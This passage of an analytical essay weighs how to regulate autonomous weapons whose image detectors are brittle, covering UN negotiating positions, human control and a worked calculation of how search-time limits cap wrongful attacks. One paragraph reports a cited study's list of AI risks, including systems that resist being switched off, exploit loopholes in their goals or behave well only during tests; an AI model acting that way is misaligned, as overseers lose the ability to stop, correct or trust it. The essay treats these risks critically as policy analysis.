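States have not settled the future instrument's content or legal status, and one country can still stop it from becoming binding. Negotiators could restore the language on predictability, but only if Russia and the United States both accept it. For now, each country's own reviewers decide whether a weapon with a brittle detector is lawful. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

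### Prohibition, national review or human control

The case for prohibiting unpredictable weapons starts from the duties that the law of war imposes on people. Before an attack, a commander has to judge what the weapon is likely to hit and how much harm it will do to civilians. If the weapon's detector might treat two buses differently because of a difference people cannot see, even a careful commander is partly guessing. The ICRC sees the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. A common rule would also give reviewers in different countries the same question to answer. Austria warned at the September meeting that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

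The ICRC also wants rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to change status than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and be purely civilian again by the afternoon. Restricting targets in this way would remove one source of error, but the detector could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

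The case for a ban on targeting people is stronger, and brittleness adds to it. When a soldier raises both hands to surrender, attacking that soldier becomes unlawful, but only a small part of the image changes. A detector must respond to that change while ignoring a shadow or a fold in a sleeve that may alter just as many pixels. Training it to be less sensitive to small changes in general could make it worse at recognising surrender.

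Opponents of new rules point out that the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States largely prefers national controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

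The best argument on this side is that "predictable" is ambiguous. It could mean that testers know a detector's average error rate, that they know its worst case, or that they know in advance what label it will give each image. Very few learned detectors would meet the last standard, and some that fail it make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. A ban based on that standard could therefore force an army to use a less accurate weapon. National reviewers are better placed to judge individual cases because they can see classified test data and know how their forces will use a weapon.

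This is a better reason to define the terms, as the chair tried to do, than to delete them. The Pentagon already requires its weapons to be "sufficiently robust", which is no more precise. National review also depends on the reviewer's independence and technical knowledge, and outsiders usually can't check either. Careful review of a country's own weapons does little to protect it from a rival's poorly reviewed ones.

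Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini instead treat the experiments in which slight alterations fooled image classifiers as a reason for stricter human control over weapons. A person would often ignore the alterations that mislead a model, so an operator can catch errors that a second, similar model would repeat. An enemy who learned how to make the software mistake a school bus for a target could provoke an attack on the bus, and the operator might be the only remaining safeguard.

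Their argument doesn't require proof of how predictable the detector is, but it works only if operators see the scene for themselves and have time to think, which the Patriot crews of 2003 mostly did not. It is most persuasive for attacks on targets near civilians when the radio link works, and least persuasive for a ship under missile attack. In September, the United States and Russia removed from the UN text a review of AI-identified targets that would have moved it towards this position.

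### Whether limits on use can make a brittle weapon predictable enough

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that testing cannot ensure predictability. They were responding to the September 2024 version of the UN text, which they thought placed too much confidence in testing and human oversight. In their view, "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure", nobody understands or controls the inner workings of learned models, and these models become less accurate as the world changes.

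Some of the risks they list concern agents that pursue goals or continue to learn, such as systems that resist being switched off, exploit loopholes in their goals or behave well only during tests. These risks have little to do with a target detector with fixed weights, which takes in a picture, returns labels and has no means of ignoring a stop command. Lundgren and Wood agree that weapons that learn during use almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that armed forces require, but they see this as a reason not to define all autonomous weapons as systems that learn during use. Under the December 2025 draft, states were also to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through real-time learning.

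The points about opaque models and changing conditions do apply to detectors. Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) likewise list poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons. Colijn and Podar support their case with invented scenarios rather than experiments. The evidence on rare failures also supports it, since even 300 independent trials without an error are consistent with a 1 per cent error rate.

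It doesn't follow that the weapon's effects are unpredictable. A commander can limit what the weapon is able to reach, and those limits hold whatever the detector does. Suppose that one civilian truck an hour uses a road, arriving at random, and that the road is empty when the Army's munition begins its search. The munition can attack only once. If it searches for *t* hours and wrongly attacks a share *p* of the trucks that arrive, the chance of a wrong attack, if no launcher appears, is

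1 − e^(−*pt*)

| Length of search | Attacks every truck | Attacks one truck in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% | 0.08% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 0.5% |
| 3 hours | 95% | 3% |

The middle column is calculated from only a traffic count and the search time, so it doesn't depend on how well the model performs. Even a detector that mistook every truck for a launcher would hit one on only 8 per cent of five-minute searches. The last column also takes the test results into account, which cuts the risk for a five-minute search about a hundredfold. Testing and limits therefore reduce the risk in different ways, and the argument need not rest on either alone. However, a five-minute search will find far fewer launchers than a longer one.

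The limits shift part of the problem from predicting the model to predicting civilians. If a nearby town evacuates along the road, 40 trucks may arrive within five minutes, making the previous day's traffic count useless. The commander needs recent surveillance and a way to cancel the attack. A munition without a radio link can't receive the cancellation, so its search must end before the surveillance is out of date.

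A limit on target type gives much less protection than a limit on place, because the detector has to apply it. Colijn and Podar's argument is therefore weak against a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea, where the limit on place provides most of the protection. On a road full of trucks, only the detector separates civilians from targets, and their doubts about testing are much harder to answer. A reviewer could reasonably approve the same weapon for use at sea and refuse it for use on the road.
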